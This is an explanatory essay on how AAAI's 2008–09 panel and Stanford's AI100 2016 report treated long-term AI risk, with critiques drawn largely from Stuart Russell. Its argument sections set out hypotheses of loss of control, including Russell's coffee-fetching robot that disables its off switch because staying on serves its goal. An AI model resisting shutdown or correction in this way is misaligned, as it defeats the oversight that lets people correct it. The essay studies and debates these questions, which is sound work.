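# What professional AI bodies officially said about long-term AI risk, 2015 to 2021

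## Which bodies issued statements, and what worry were they answering?

Between 2015 and 2021, professional societies of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and engineers, and expert panels staffed by those researchers, published reports, policies and articles on how AI might affect society. Most of these texts treated superintelligent machines as a remote or unfounded worry, or did not discuss them. In AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), seventeen experts found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". One of the twelve takeaways from the same project's third report, published in November 2026, is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026).

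### The worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, though bodies define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. In the 2010s people used "long-term risk" for the dangers of future, far more capable AI, including loss of control and human extinction. They contrasted it with near-term harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, accidents and job loss.

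The basic argument for long-term risk begins with the possibility that engineers will one day build AI that outperforms people at planning, persuasion, science and engineering. Such a system would pursue whatever goals its design and training gave it, and these may differ from what its developers or users intended, a fault known as misalignment. Greater ability would not by itself correct a wrong goal. A system is more likely to reach any goal if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. If it outmatches the people who try to stop it, they will fail and may not get a second attempt.

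The argument does not assume that AI would be malicious or conscious. Strictly, it does not assume an intelligence explosion either, though one would make matters worse, mainly by leaving people less time to notice and fix a fault. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who founded AI100, acknowledged this in *Reflections and Framing* (2014), which distinguished scenarios in which dangerous systems arise by slow refinement from those in which they arise fast. So a body that gives good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion has answered only part of the argument.

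### The public debate of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the case for worrying about long-term AI risk in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That August Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, speculated in a tweet that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported. When an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him about AI on 24 October, Musk replied that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also thought governments should begin to regulate AI development, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* noted. Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) took its headline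 from another of his phrases.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December. When the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the technology he used to communicate, he answered that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. His reasoning, given in a longer quotation on an Imperial College London page, was Good's intelligence explosion: such an AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

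By the following spring, a cruder version of the worry was also circulating. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, described Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as alarmed by self-aware machines intent on harming the human race. Hawking's reasoning doesn't require machines to be self-aware or to want to do harm, so dismissing the film version as silly doesn't refute it.

AI researchers entered the debate as a group in January 2015. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works on threats to humanity's existence, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January and then issued an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and reports over 70 initial signatories; the count later passed 11,000. Four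 days after the letter, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for the kind of research it proposed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended research in law, economics, computer security and AI itself, with a single aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter, which had an attached document listing research directions, was easy to sign because it did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. Bostrom signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main scientific society. One can infer very little from a signature alone about what the signatory thought of superintelligence.

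### The bodies, and how much their statements commit them

Dietterich's society was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest scientific society in the field (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the corresponding body for computing as a whole. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) serves engineers and also writes technical standards for industry. AI100 (the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence) is a Stanford University project, launched in 2014, that reports on the state of AI every five years. It has no members to represent. A Standing Committee sets the task for each report and recruits a Study Panel to write it.

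How far a statement commits a professional body depends on how the statement was produced. When a society adopts a policy, its board or an authorised committee approves the wording. The text then remains the society's position until the society changes it, even if some members disagree.

A commissioned report is a looser kind of statement, because the commissioning body chooses the question and the authors, but the authors are responsible for the conclusions. The choice of question can matter as much as the answer, since a panel may not address subjects outside its task. AI100's commissioning committee also reads drafts closely. In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the panel thanked the committee for comments "on everything from tone to detailed word choices".

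Two AAAI leaders published an article on AI risk in 2015. It carried the prestige of their offices, but the society had not voted on it. The open letter of January 2015 committed only the people who signed it. AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its letters section at the end of that year as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter was not AAAI policy, even though AAAI's president had signed it and AAAI's magazine had published it.

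### AAAI's panel of 2008–09

The profession had examined the worry some years before Bostrom's book. In 2008 Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He told The New York Times that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because so many people had become vocal about the rise of intelligent machines. He was openly impatient with some of them and compared their ideas to the Rapture.

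The panel's terms were still fairly open. According to AAAI's page about the panel, its 25 participants were asked to consider the prospect that machines might match or surpass human intelligence. They were also to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies constraining autonomous systems would be useful. David McAllester led a group on the pace of progress and human control, Milind Tambe led one on disruptive advances in the nearer term, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law.

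After some months of email and telephone calls, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI lists nineteen attendees. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes, after halting some of their own experiments. The panel's chairs liked the association with that meeting but saw limits to it. In the interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the biologists had faced fast and urgent developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

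The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They also passed on a recommendation that scientists tell people and organisations that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why they themselves were comfortable, describe the good that AI could do, and turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

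The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, never set out this rationale. They did not estimate when human-level AI might arrive, object to any particular step of Good's argument, or record how many panellists shared the scepticism. The remark in their report about disappointing progress comes closest to a reason. It supports the view that the danger is distant, but has no bearing on whether people could control such machines once they existed.

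The panel still agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate different classes of accelerating intelligence, because only then could anyone better understand how likely such a thing was and how dangerous. If researchers still needed a definition before they could properly judge the likelihood, the panel's outreach advice, to assure the public that the likelihood was low, was premature.

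The other groups gave more concrete warnings. They foresaw malicious software that would learn about its victims over long periods and then act in secret, and they urged research on defenses before there was any evidence of such crimes. They also asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how dealing with machines that simulate feelings would affect people. These near-term concerns made a stronger impression on at least one participant, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. He told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking that the best-known futurists' predictions were far off, and that the meeting made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of data collected on people's private lives.

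The chairs called their report interim and said a final one was still to come, but AAAI's page on the panel offers only one report, theirs. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who had been on the panel, later summarized its findings with a different emphasis. Her slides for a 2015 conference, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list among the findings that the field must pay attention to rising concerns about superintelligence, and that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. The interim report says "some panelists" asked for more research, but it doesn't mention any who thought the danger was real. The two documents don't show whether the chairs played down a disagreement in 2009 or Grosz was interpreting the panel in light of the six years since.

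### What changed in five years

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides looking back on the panel "5 years later", Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 favoured careful study without much urgency. The panellists had found warnings from outside AI alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Selman thought a "good fraction" of AI researchers now felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

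His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning, assuming that information about the world would somehow reach the system. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Stanley, the Stanford car of 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once software could recognise images and speech, engineers could connect it to these older methods, and many of them became usable at the same time.

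Perception had improved because of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Selman observed that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and that only computing power and data had been missing, both of which had to grow by several orders of magnitude. He added that the field had not predicted this success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on an unprecedented scale. He still counted common sense and the deeper meaning of language as unknowns, and he saw no consensus on what to do. He suggested building in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a system as it runs.

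This is Selman's impression as a well-placed insider, and he offered no survey to back it, but it fits the 2009 report rather well. If the panel was unworried mostly because progress was slow, we would expect researchers to worry more as they saw progress speed up, and all of Selman's reasons for the change concern the speed of progress.

### The same people, later on

Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so he took them to Stanford, where they became the basis for AI100. In his founding memo, he listed loss of control as one of eighteen topics, commenting that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

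Eleven of the 25 people on the AAAI panel wrote or oversaw at least one of the first two AI100 reports. The 2016 report had seventeen authors, five of whom had served on the AAAI panel: Peter Stone (who chaired the Study Panel), Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe. Grosz (the chair), Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Mitchell, who had also served on the AAAI panel, made up four of the seven members of the Standing Committee that oversaw the report. The overlap was smaller in 2021. Craig Boutilier was the only AAAI panellist among that report's seventeen authors, and Stone (now chair), Grosz and Sheila McIlraith sat on the thirteen-member Standing Committee.

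Agreement between the 2009 panel and the 2016 report therefore counts for less than agreement between two independent groups would. But at least eight of the 25 signed the January 2015 letter, so the group was not made up only of sceptics. The signatories included Etzioni, Parkes, Mitchell, Mackworth and Horvitz, who all went on to work on the 2016 report. The connection has lasted. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) names McIlraith as chair of the Standing Committee behind the third report, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, another signatory of the 2015 letter, as chair of that report's Study Panel.

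## What did the 2016 Stanford report say about superintelligence?

The 2016 report touches on superintelligence in about a dozen sentences, most of them in the opening pages, but does not discuss it as such. In the best known of these sentences, the report denies only that AI is an imminent threat. Two years earlier, the project's founder had listed much harder questions for it to study.

The entry on loss of control in Horvitz's 2014 framing memo consists largely of questions. Horvitz asked whether loss of control was possible, how it could come about, what people could do in advance to make it less likely, and what research would help them understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He wrote that studies might reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by recommending work and policies that would make them less likely.

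Horvitz also touched on the subject in three other entries in the memo. Under "safety and autonomy", he asked how engineers could specify and verify the safe behaviour of an autonomous system, and whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help. He noted that advances there would also matter for loss of control. The other two entries are mainly about people's fears. In one, he asked what lies behind fears of "superintelligences" and how popular media feed them. In the other, he asked whether anxiety that some consider "premature or erroneous" might slow or stop valuable research. Overall, he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced.

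### From eighteen topics to one city

Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed the project, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, but the Standing Committee decided what the first panel would study. Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Stone, who chaired the panel, recalled in a 2018 article that the committee had expected to spend several years on such choices but shortened the schedule within months because AI was entering daily life and attracting public scrutiny so quickly. The committee wrote the panel's task in the summer of 2015, and the panel began work that autumn.

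The committee considered surveying AI's subfields, closely studying one technology such as machine learning, or closely studying one area of application such as healthcare. It settled on everyday life in 2030, which it narrowed to large cities and then to a typical North American city. Grosz and Stone said the last step was due to limited time, as the panel could not have done justice to the variety of cities around the world. In The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016), Grosz said the committee chose a city as the setting to avoid isolated topics and to place them in the world, "because that's where you really see the impact happening".

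According to Grosz and Stone, the panel's task was to identify possible advances in AI over fifteen years and their influence on daily life in cities. The panel also had to specify the scientific, engineering, legal and policy work these advances required, and consider how to steer the results towards the good of society. Grosz and Stone's description of the task includes nothing about loss of control or about AI after 2030.

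The panel chose the eight domains where AI seemed most likely to have an impact within fifteen years: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. This criterion favours products already close to market.

The committee said in the preface that the study's focus on cities excluded military applications, and added that it did not mean to minimise their importance. It gave no such notice about long-term risk, though a study of city life in 2030 leaves little room for that either. The preface therefore doesn't tell readers that nobody had asked the panel to examine loss of control, and a verdict that seems to settle the matter appears on the next page.

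### The authors

Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the seventeen-member panel. Twelve other members worked at universities: Erik Brynjolfsson and Julie Shah (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Ryan Calo (Washington), Greg Hager (Johns Hopkins), Julia Hirschberg (Columbia), Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan (Indian Institute of Technology Bombay), Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan), Kevin Leyton-Brown (British Columbia), David Parkes (Harvard), William Press (Texas), AnnaLee Saxenian (Berkeley) and Milind Tambe (Southern California). The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, and Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects.

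Most members of the 2016 panel were AI researchers, and the others came from law, political science, policy and economics. AI100 does not list philosophy among the panel's fields, although AAAI's 2008–09 panel had drawn on philosophers. Grosz and Stone conceded that haste had left the 2016 panel less diverse in field and geography than they would have liked.

The members held online brainstorming sessions and drafted sections of the report in a single day at AAAI's conference in February 2016. After several rounds of revision, they met again in July and agreed on their main messages, which they printed in the margins. The report, about 28,000 words long, came out on 1 September.

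### The passages that bear on long-term risk

The table gives each relevant passage in AI100's report, with its page and whatever support the panel offered for it.

| Page | What the panel wrote | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (executive summary) | "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" | The sentence that follows it |
| 4 | No one has developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and no one is likely to "in the near future" | None |
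| 5 | If society meets AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", missteps will slow it or drive it underground and so impede safety work | A predicted chain of effects, without an example |
| 6 (overview) | "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible" | None |
| 7 | No approach that the panel considered suggests a "general purpose" AI exists at present | Each application takes years of specialised research |
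| 10 | Near-term systems are unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", though people may use AI to do harm | None |
| 10 and 48 | Misunderstanding could fuel opposition to AI, and badly informed regulation would do damage | A comparison of privacy rules in five countries |
| 12 | AI gets better "in a continual, incremental way" | A remark that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it |
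| 39 | The loss of all human jobs within one generation is "highly unlikely" | Employment usually changes gradually |
| 42 | Advances will come "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves" | None, and the panel added that small improvements can occasionally lead to "game-changing applications" |
| 46 | AI may "behave in ways designers do not expect" | Legal reasoning about who should pay for unforeseeable harm |

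The finding on page 4 is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it addresses only whether AI is an imminent threat. The sentence supporting it covers only machines that exist or that people might build soon. The panel did not define "the near future", but the period it studied ended in 2030, so someone who expected dangerous AI in 2045 could have agreed with both sentences.

The remark about superhuman robots on page 6 goes much further, because it gives no date and concerns what is possible at all. It follows a sentence about films and novels, so the panel may have meant only the robot armies seen in films. Readers in the field took it more broadly. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the claim controversial in MIT Technology Review's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016). The claim is also hard to reconcile with page 12, where the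 panel placed the human brain and the pocket calculator on one spectrum of intelligence, differing in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" rather than in kind.

Stone cared most about the point on page 7 about specialisation. He told The Daily Texan that the biggest misconception was that a single artificial intelligence existed that could be "sprinkled on any application to make it smarter". Stone thought progress on self-driving cars brought laundry-folding robots no closer, although people assume that if a car can drive itself, a robot ought to be able to fold their laundry. This is a claim about how researchers built AI in 2016, and it is the closest thing in the table to a technical reason for thinking superintelligence is distant.

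### The case against fear and regulation

The panel argued more about people's reactions to AI than about AI's long-term dangers. Its warning about regulation appears in three versions, each blaming something slightly different. On page 10, the "tragic mistake" is "inappropriate regulatory activity" in the main text and poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation in the margin. On page 48, it is public opposition to beneficial technology, caused by misunderstanding and "scare-mongering", and stifling regulation is only "similarly counterproductive". The margin version spread furthest, since Grosz and Stone reprinted it in 2018 among the report's most important messages.

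None of the three is an argument against regulation itself. The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one domain to another. It wanted separate rules for separate industries. Stone put this mildly on the day the report was published. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, 2016) quoted him as saying that "there is a right way and a wrong way".

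As evidence, the panel cited a multi-year study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who sat on AI100's Standing Committee. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules had led companies to treat privacy as a matter of avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement had led companies to hire privacy staff and take responsibility themselves. The panel hoped for a similar "virtuous cycle" in AI. The comparison offers some insight into how firms respond to rules when a failure is visible and correctable. The panel was not considering failures that nobody could correct afterwards, so it did not ask whether the comparison would apply to them.

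### What the panel left out

The panel did not answer the questions in Horvitz's entry on loss of control. It did not ask whether people could restrain systems more capable than themselves, how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal, or what would happen if it resisted correction. It did not discuss an intelligence explosion, although it expected gradual progress, which counts against one. It attributed exaggerated fears to films, novels and "the popular press" and named nobody who held them, even though Bostrom's book and the warnings of Hawking and Musk were less than three years old.

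The 2030 horizon only partly explains this silence, since the panel looked well past it when discussing work. On page 39 it considered a future in which most citizens' labour is worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living. It raised the possibility of a guaranteed basic income, and suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" might one day support us as grown children support ageing parents. The panel thought it "not too soon" for a public debate on sharing the gains. It was therefore willing to say that a distant, uncertain outcome deserved early attention when the subject was income, but it did not say this about control.

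The report's passage on liability comes closest to discussing superintelligence. The panel observed that if AI behaves in ways its designers did not expect, courts that compensate only for foreseeable injuries may leave a blameless victim to bear the loss. The argument about misalignment also starts from unexpected behaviour, but the panel asked who should pay for the damage and did not discuss how to prevent such behaviour in a very capable system.

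Grosz and Stone later confirmed that some of the omission was deliberate. The panel had chosen not to give much weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, however common these were in the press, because it wanted a "balanced and sober assessment" from people at the centre of the field. That is a reasonable policy for a short public report, but it means the panel had judged some views too extreme before it wrote, and it did not give its reasons in the report.

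### What it recommended instead

On pages 43 and 44, AI100's panel made three recommendations. The first was that government at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. At least sixteen federal agencies already governed sectors where AI was relevant. The panel feared that officials who did not understand a system might block a promising application, or might take a company's word and approve a sensitive one that nobody had properly vetted.

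The second was to remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems. The panel was mainly concerned about two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans circumventing technical locks. Both were ambiguous about whether academics and journalists could reverse-engineer a company's AI system. The panel argued that without such research, nobody could hold the makers of consequential systems to account.

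The report's third recommendation was to increase public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society, an area in which it said the country was underinvesting. It proposed questions about self-driving car crashes, medical device failures, unlawful discrimination, and protection for workers whose skills had lost their value.

The recommendations include safety among the things that researchers should learn to "assess and affect", and a government with more expertise would be better placed to deal with any risk from AI, including long-term ones. But the panel did not recommend the technical programme in Horvitz's memo, on verifying the behaviour of autonomous systems and getting them to ask for help. The committee had suggested that a later panel look into military uses, but the panel made no such suggestion for loss of control.

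### "Not imminent" becomes "no threat"

The institutions behind the report did not publicize its finding about humankind. Stanford News led with jobs and the sharing of benefits and left the finding out, although it quoted Grosz's hope that openness about the design of AI would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion". Harvard Gazette's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) also left it out, and said that the report was meant to start a conversation and did not offer solutions. Journalists found it themselves in the executive summary.

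GeekWire contrasted the report with the fears of Hawking and Musk and advised readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares, "at least for the next 15 years", which kept the report's time limit. A few lines later, it said the study had found no cause for "immediate concern". But the panel had written that the threat was not immediate, which is a different claim. Whether a future threat warrants concern now depends on how long people would need to prepare for it, and the panel had offered no opinion on that.

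Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* quoted the finding second-hand from Fast Company, kept the word "imminent", and reassured readers that they could forget about robot attacks "at least anytime soon". Its web address contains the words "robots", "AI" and "no threat", without the qualification about timing. The article also presented the finding as the conclusion at the end of the report, but it is a sentence in the executive summary. Georgia Tech, announcing that one of its professors had praised the report in the press, described the report as "dispelling many of the doomsday prophecies often portrayed by pop culture".

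These examples are a small part of wide coverage, and none of them grossly distorts the report. The New York Times included a time limit in its story that day, writing that for "the next decade or two" people were more likely to worry about robots taking their jobs or bumping into them on the highway. Articles tended to keep the time limit in the body but omit it from the parts that most people see. The panel was partly responsible, because a journalist who read on from page 4 to page 6 would have found it doubting that superhuman robots were even possible, and could fairly have concluded that it meant "no threat". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguished between no imminent threat and no threat at all when he told MIT Technology Review that he agreed the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the report's outlook was too rosy.

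### The organisers look back

By December 2016 Horvitz was presenting the report with a slide headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". His slides answer those concerns only with the two sentences from page 4, which are part of the report's summary. The same presentation lists loss of control among the topics of the framing memo, so Horvitz, who founded the project, had earlier asked for the subject to be studied.

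In 2018, two years after publication, the report's organisers, Grosz and Stone, gave the finding less prominence. They listed ten of the report's most important messages, all taken from its margins. The list leaves out the sentence about humankind, which the panel had never put in a margin. Grosz and Stone were blunter than the panel about general-purpose AI. The report had said that no such AI "currently" existed, but they wrote that a general-purpose capability "remains science fiction", and that people go wrong when they generalise from one intelligent behaviour to another that seems related.

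Grosz and Stone were pleased with the report's reception. Governments and scientific organisations had asked for workshops, translators had sought permission to publish it in several languages, and lecturers were using it in AI classes. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the launch of the country's AI strategy. Grosz and Stone also credited the report with helping to shape a series of White House workshops and the resulting documents. It probably had more influence on the documents than on the workshops, because GeekWire reported on the day of publication that the White House was already reviewing the workshops' results.

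The only criticism from readers that they reported was that the panel had limited diversity, and the Standing Committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities. They did not mention the objection that the report had been too quick to dismiss long-term risk. When the report came out, Grosz told The Daily Texan, "We cannot predict even 50 years in the future, let alone a hundred years".

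## What reasons were given for calling the danger remote, and were they good ones?

The 2016 Study Panel's remarks amount to five arguments, though the panel never set out its reasons as a connected argument. Most of the five depend on an unstated premise, so the premises listed below are partly a reconstruction, and a panellist might have worded some of them differently. The panel's most persistent critic was Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. He answered arguments like these before and after the report came out, most fully in *Human Compatible* (2019).

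### No machine has lasting goals of its own

1. A machine can threaten humankind only if it has lasting goals and intentions of its own (unstated).
2. No such machine exists, and nobody is likely to build one in the near future.
3. So AI is not an imminent threat to humankind.

The conclusion follows, and the panel was right about the machines that existed in 2016. The weak point is the unstated premise, which Russell had already argued against in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016. His example was a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Even that instruction gives the robot a reason to disable its off switch or get rid of anyone who might interfere, so a goal that people supply can be as dangerous as one that a machine forms for itself.

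Yann LeCun of Facebook often made a point close to the panel's, that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from a chapter of his book. He argued that staying switched on will help a machine achieve whatever objective engineers give it.

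Rodney Brooks, who sat on the 2016 panel, made the subtler objection that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it without understanding that it was causing those people problems. Russell accepted that the program might understand this, but if its objective leaves out the harm, understanding the harm gives it no reason to stop. This is an instance of what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because engineers have made it a better driver.

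The best defence of the panel's argument is panellist Oren Etzioni's claim that intelligence and autonomy are different things. People might build a very capable system that answers questions and never acts. In an online discussion of Etzioni's essay *AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter thought that anyone who considers general intelligence and autonomy inseparable should show this much more rigorously, which seems fair. The coffee robot will resist being switched off only if it can recognise that it has a switch, predict that someone will press it, and plan a way to avoid that, and no robot in 2016 could do all three.

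Russell's remedy also suggests that whether a capable machine resists correction depends on its design. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those values are. Such a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off, because doing so would probably prevent something that people do not want. Somebody still has to work out how to build such a machine, and Russell described the research on learning human values as still in its infancy.

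This argument was therefore sound for the next few years but weak for later decades. The panel's survey of research trends gave a reason to expect change. AI100's report described reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which sequences of actions earn a reward, as shifting the field from recognising patterns to making decisions. The panel thought it would help AI move towards "taking actions in the real world", which describes machines that pursue goals.

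### Each system does one job

1. Every AI application takes years of specialised work and performs one kind of task.
2. Progress on separate tasks does not add up to general intelligence.
3. So general intelligence is a long way off.

The report contains only the claim about specialised work. Stone added the next step in the argument when he told a reporter that self-driving cars had not brought laundry-folding robots any closer.

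This was probably the panel's best argument, because it drew on what the members knew at first hand. In an appendix, they also recalled that AI still had no significant practical successes thirty years after the field's founding, and that interest fell and funding dried up in the mid-1980s. Researchers who had lived through that "AI winter" had good reason to distrust grand forecasts. The panel had some technical grounds for doubt too. It expected researchers to run into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone and to return to some older methods. It noted that deep learning was only beginning to influence robotics, largely because the labelled examples it learns from were far harder to collect there.

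But the argument judges methods by their products. A trained system may do only one thing even though the method that produced it works on many. The panel knew this about deep learning, and wrote that the same family of algorithms had transformed computer vision, made speech recognition practical on telephones and was making inroads into language. Russell later pointed out that reinforcement learning algorithms are completely general, in the sense that they accept any reward signal. If one method can learn many tasks, researchers may find a way to train one system on many of them, and the years of specialised work behind each product in 2016 would then be a poor measure of how much work remained.

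The panel's own account of self-driving cars should also have made it cautious. In 2004, research teams failed to complete a desert driving contest run by the American military's research agency. The panel said the next eight years brought "speedy and surprising progress", and added that few people in 2000 had predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying such cars by 2015. It called AI's overall rate of progress "patchy and unpredictable", which is a reason for uncertainty about general AI rather than confidence that it is far away. Max Tegmark made a similar objection on the day the report appeared, suggesting to MIT Technology Review that the panel may have been too hasty in dismissing the risks from unforeseen shifts in technology.

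The panel could also be defended with an argument from a later work. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about general AI rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes, and that people who predict a transformation of society carry a heavy burden of proof. The historian Henry Adams, for example, extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a law of ever-faster progress, which he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A sceptic can fairly ask why newer extrapolations should be any better.

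The burden of proof depends on the claim, though. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who think it likely. They place Bostrom in the second, more modest group, although they suspect that his book shows some belief in inevitability. Someone who only wants precautions can claim even less, since they need to show only that the probability is high enough to be worth insuring against. The fact that AI products were specialised in 2016 did not bring that probability anywhere near zero.

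### Superhuman machines may be impossible

1. Superhuman machines are probably impossible.
2. Something impossible cannot harm anyone.
3. So superhuman machines are probably no danger.

The case for calling the danger remote depends on the claim of impossibility, for which the panel gave no reason. In a passage from *Human Compatible* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell found it surprising that AI researchers themselves were making this claim. To his knowledge, this was the first time serious researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and they were saying it during extremely rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. He wrote that the report provided "no arguments or evidence whatever", and he wondered what evidence could show that no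 physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

The comparison with cancer biologists works only if superhuman AI is the field's goal. Russell thought it was. His lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, give the aim as creating intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better", and add that researchers believe they can succeed, limited only by ingenuity and physics. The panel defined the field more modestly, as a branch of computer science that studies intelligence by synthesizing it. Someone who holds that view can doubt that superhuman machines are possible without giving up on the field, because studying intelligence this way doesn't require surpassing human intelligence.

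Russell also read the sentence rather broadly, since the panel had not said that human-level AI was impossible. The sentence is reasonable if the panel meant only film robots, but then it has no bearing on superintelligence. If the panel did mean superintelligence, it should have given an argument.

The panel had ruled out one possible argument, that the human brain has some property no machine can share, when it wrote that its view of intelligence "grants no special status to the human brain". Another possible argument starts from the panel's belief that intelligence has many dimensions. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, concluded from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees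 survive only because humans let them.

One can also doubt superintelligence more cautiously. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom himself thought it was likely, but not guaranteed, to be technologically feasible. Outright disbelief was not confined to a fringe either. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a quarter of the 80 respondents to a 2016 poll by Etzioni answered "never" when asked when superintelligence would arrive. But even if superintelligence is probably impossible, that is weak reassurance. If "probably" means four chances in five, the remaining one-in-five chance that it is possible is far higher than the risk that engineers accept for a bridge or an aircraft.

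Russell suspected that the real cause was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) took this approach further. It analysed the causes of such scepticism and suggested ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Russell may have been right about his colleagues' motives, but he offered no evidence, and people can hold a correct belief for a bad reason. His stronger point was that the panel had given no argument.

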